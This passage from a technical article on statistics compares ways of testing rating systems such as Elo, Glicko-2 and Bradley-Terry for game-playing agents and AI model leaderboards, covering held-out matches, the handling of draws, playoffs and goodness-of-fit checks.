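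The replay's games were also a subset of the reference's games, so some of the same chance results affected both rankings. Rankings from two separate tournaments would probably agree on fewer pairs. A reference is most useful if none of its matches were used to compute the ranking being tested.

### Matches left out of the fit

A tester can fit the ratings to part of the match record and use them to predict the rest. This needs no separate tournament and works for ladders as well as round robins. It also works when people disagree about what strength means, because the predictions are compared with recorded results.

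Testing on a random sample of held-out matches favours Bradley-Terry if log loss measures the error. Bradley-Terry maximises the likelihood of the matches it is fitted to, which is the same as minimising their log loss, so no other set of ratings with one fixed rating per agent can do better on them. With many matches per agent, that advantage carries over to the held-out matches. Predicting each match from earlier ones, as *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* did, favours online methods if the agents change. In both cases the held-out matches follow the original schedule, so errors on pairs that rarely meet have little effect on a method's score.

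The result of such a test depends on details such as how it treats draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, compared Elo, Glicko-2, an online form of Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill on three sets of 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes between AI models, with draws making up 30% to 40% of the votes. They went through the votes in order, predicting a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw if the two expected scores were close enough, with the cut-off tuned on the first 5% of votes.

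They then repeated the test without changing any rating after a draw, but still made a prediction for every vote. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the two smaller sets, which cover models that search the web and models that interpret images.

| Method | Search, all updates | Search, draws ignored | Images, all updates | Images, draws ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% |
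| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% |
| Online Bradley-Terry | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% |

Elo trailed the other three systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and those three were about level. Ignoring draws raised accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws specifically.

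The gap between Elo and online Bradley-Terry is weak evidence about the two models, because both use nearly the same update. Online Bradley-Terry treats a draw as a win plus a loss, which doubles the step for draws. The two otherwise differ only in settings such as the step size, which the paper does not report. A K-factor that makes ratings noisy could account for most of Elo's deficit.

Tang and colleagues argue that draws in these votes reflect the question more than the models. They had GPT-4.1 grade the questions behind 3,000 votes. The easiest questions produced draws 37% more often than expected, and the most objective ones 35% more often. The gap in rating hardly mattered, except that the 10% of pairs furthest apart drew slightly less often than the rest. Counting a draw as half a win each pulls two ratings together, which is a mistake if the draw only means that the question was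 easy. Draws in chess may be better evidence of equal strength. An organiser can check whether counting draws helps by refitting the ratings without them and comparing predictions on held-out matches.

### Why the best predictor can have the wrong order

Suppose three agents X, Y and Z play equally often. X is truly 10 points stronger than Y, and Y is 400 points stronger than Z. One method ranks Y above X but gets the distance to Z almost right. Another ranks all three correctly but puts Z only 200 points below Y.

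| Ratings | X above Y | Y above Z | Log loss | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 10 | 400 | 0.430 | 77.9% |
| Top two swapped | −10 | 410 | 0.431 | 77.0% |
| Gap to Z too small | 10 | 200 | 0.479 | 77.9% |

The method with the wrong order has a much lower log loss. Swapping X and Y changes the predicted chance for one pairing from 51.4% to 48.6%, which barely raises the loss. The other method underestimates the gap to Z, so two of the three pairings look much less certain than they are. But it predicts a larger share of winners correctly, because that measure depends only on which agent has the higher rating. A tester who cares about the order should therefore report this share too, preferably for close pairs, where ranking errors happen.

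When one strength per agent does not describe the results, even the best possible ratings can rank the agents in an order that some readers would reject. In the altered version of the A, B and C table, the single ratings with the lowest log loss put A above B, even though B is the Condorcet winner.

### A separate playoff

A playoff consists of new matches, so it can show that a ranking's leaders came out on top by chance. Its format also affects which rating it favours. A round-robin playoff favours Bradley-Terry again. A knockout in which the top seeds start against the weakest qualifiers favours the rating used for seeding. Knockouts also reward winning individual pairings more than winning many games in total. In the altered table, B would usually win a best-of-99 series against A, even though Bradley-Terry ranks A first.

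An agent with a 55% chance of winning each battle wins a 99-battle series about 84% of the time, but an agent with a 10-point rating lead wins it only 61% of the time. The series measures the rating gap between two agents with a standard error of about 35 points, compared with about 31 for a Bradley-Terry fit after 250 even matches each, the PokéAgent minimum. The series is therefore no more precise than the ranking it is supposed to confirm, so a narrow upset is a poor reason to discard that ranking.

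The score of a series is better evidence of relative strength than the winner alone. Suppose one agent is either 35 rating points stronger or 35 points weaker than its opponent. It is about 5 times as likely to win the series if it is the stronger one. That ratio is only 2.7 for a 50–45 win, but 83 for a 50–28 win, as in the Gen 1 PokéAgent final.

A knockout also tests only a small part of the ranking, because eight teams form 28 pairs but the bracket plays only seven series. If the best team wins 55% of battles against every opponent, it wins the three series needed to take the tournament about 60% of the time.

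To choose between two rating methods, an organiser should arrange series between agents that the methods rank in opposite orders. Even this takes many series. If the true gaps are 15 points, the correct method predicts the winner of each series 67% of the time. Over twenty series it would get about 13 right, and random guessing would do at least that well 13% of the time.

New matches are a weaker test if the agents have practised against the opponents. In the Tsinghua study, the language models revised their programs after seeing full results against the archived human programs. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that their ratings do not measure how well the programs would do against unseen opponents.

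### Testing whether one strength per agent fits

Bradley-Terry is a better candidate for ground truth if the organiser has checked how well it fits the matches. The organiser can do three such checks with the match record alone.

**Predicted and observed wins for each pair.** If agent $i$ won $w_{ij}$ of its $N_{ij}$ matches against $j$, and the fit gives it a chance of $p_{ij}$, the surprise in standard errors is

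$$z_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - N_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sqrt{N_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}.$$

If the model is right, the squares of these values should add up to about the number of pairs minus the number of independent rating differences. For three agents that is 3 − 2 = 1, and chance produces a sum above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The original A, B and C table gives about 0.2, and the altered table gives about 28. The formula suits games without draws. Draws reduce the variance, so if a tournament has many of them, the variance should be estimated from the results.

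For fifty agents, the sum should be near 1,225 − 49 = 1,176. With hundreds of thousands of matches it will almost certainly be higher, and the size of the excess indicates how large the model's error is. If the sum is twice the expected value with 500 close matches per pair, the model's typical error is about 2.2 percentage points per pairing, or 16 rating points. Rating gaps much larger than that are safe to interpret.

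When a leaderboard combines several games, a pair's total record can match the predicted win rate even if their results in individual games don't. On Game Arena, Claude Opus 5 is rated 26 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which predicts about 54 wins in 100. The two met 378 times, and Opus 5 won 170, lost 169 and drew 39, close enough to the prediction to pass the check. But Opus 5 lost all eight chess games, and it won 54 of 68 games across four other board games, with one draw. In poker it lost 118 matches and won 82. Plomecka and colleagues report that two models differ by an average of 235 points within a single game but by 92 in the overall table. An organiser should therefore run the check separately for each game.

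**Log loss on held-out matches.** The organiser fits the ratings to most of the matches, then adds a small correction for each pair of agents based on how far its results differed from the predictions. If the corrected predictions have a lower log loss on the remaining matches, a single strength per agent misses a real effect of who plays whom. This check needs a lot of data. If the ratings give an agent a 60% chance of winning and its true chance is 55%, the error adds only 0.005 to the log loss, and detecting it with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 held-out matches.

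**Refitting on each half of the data.** A random split shows how much of the ranking is luck. If the ratings from the two halves have a correlation of $r$, the ratings from the full record should correlate with the strengths that the model is estimating at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

If an agent field has a rating spread of 130 points and each agent plays 250 even matches, ratings fitted separately to two random halves of the matches should correlate at about 0.95. This implies a correlation of 0.99 between the ratings from the full fit and the true ratings. A random split can't reveal a bad model, because both halves contain the same misfit. Splitting the matches by date shows whether the agents changed, and splitting them by opponent shows whether an agent's rating depends on whom it plays.

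Splitting the matches into random halves also avoids the circular argument. The organiser fits Bradley-Terry to the first half as the reference, then runs both Glicko and a second Bradley-Terry fit on the other half. For the twenty identical agents, neither would correlate with the reference, since the luck in the two halves is unrelated. For real agents, if Glicko comes as close to the reference as the second Bradley-Terry fit does, Glicko estimates the same strengths equally well.
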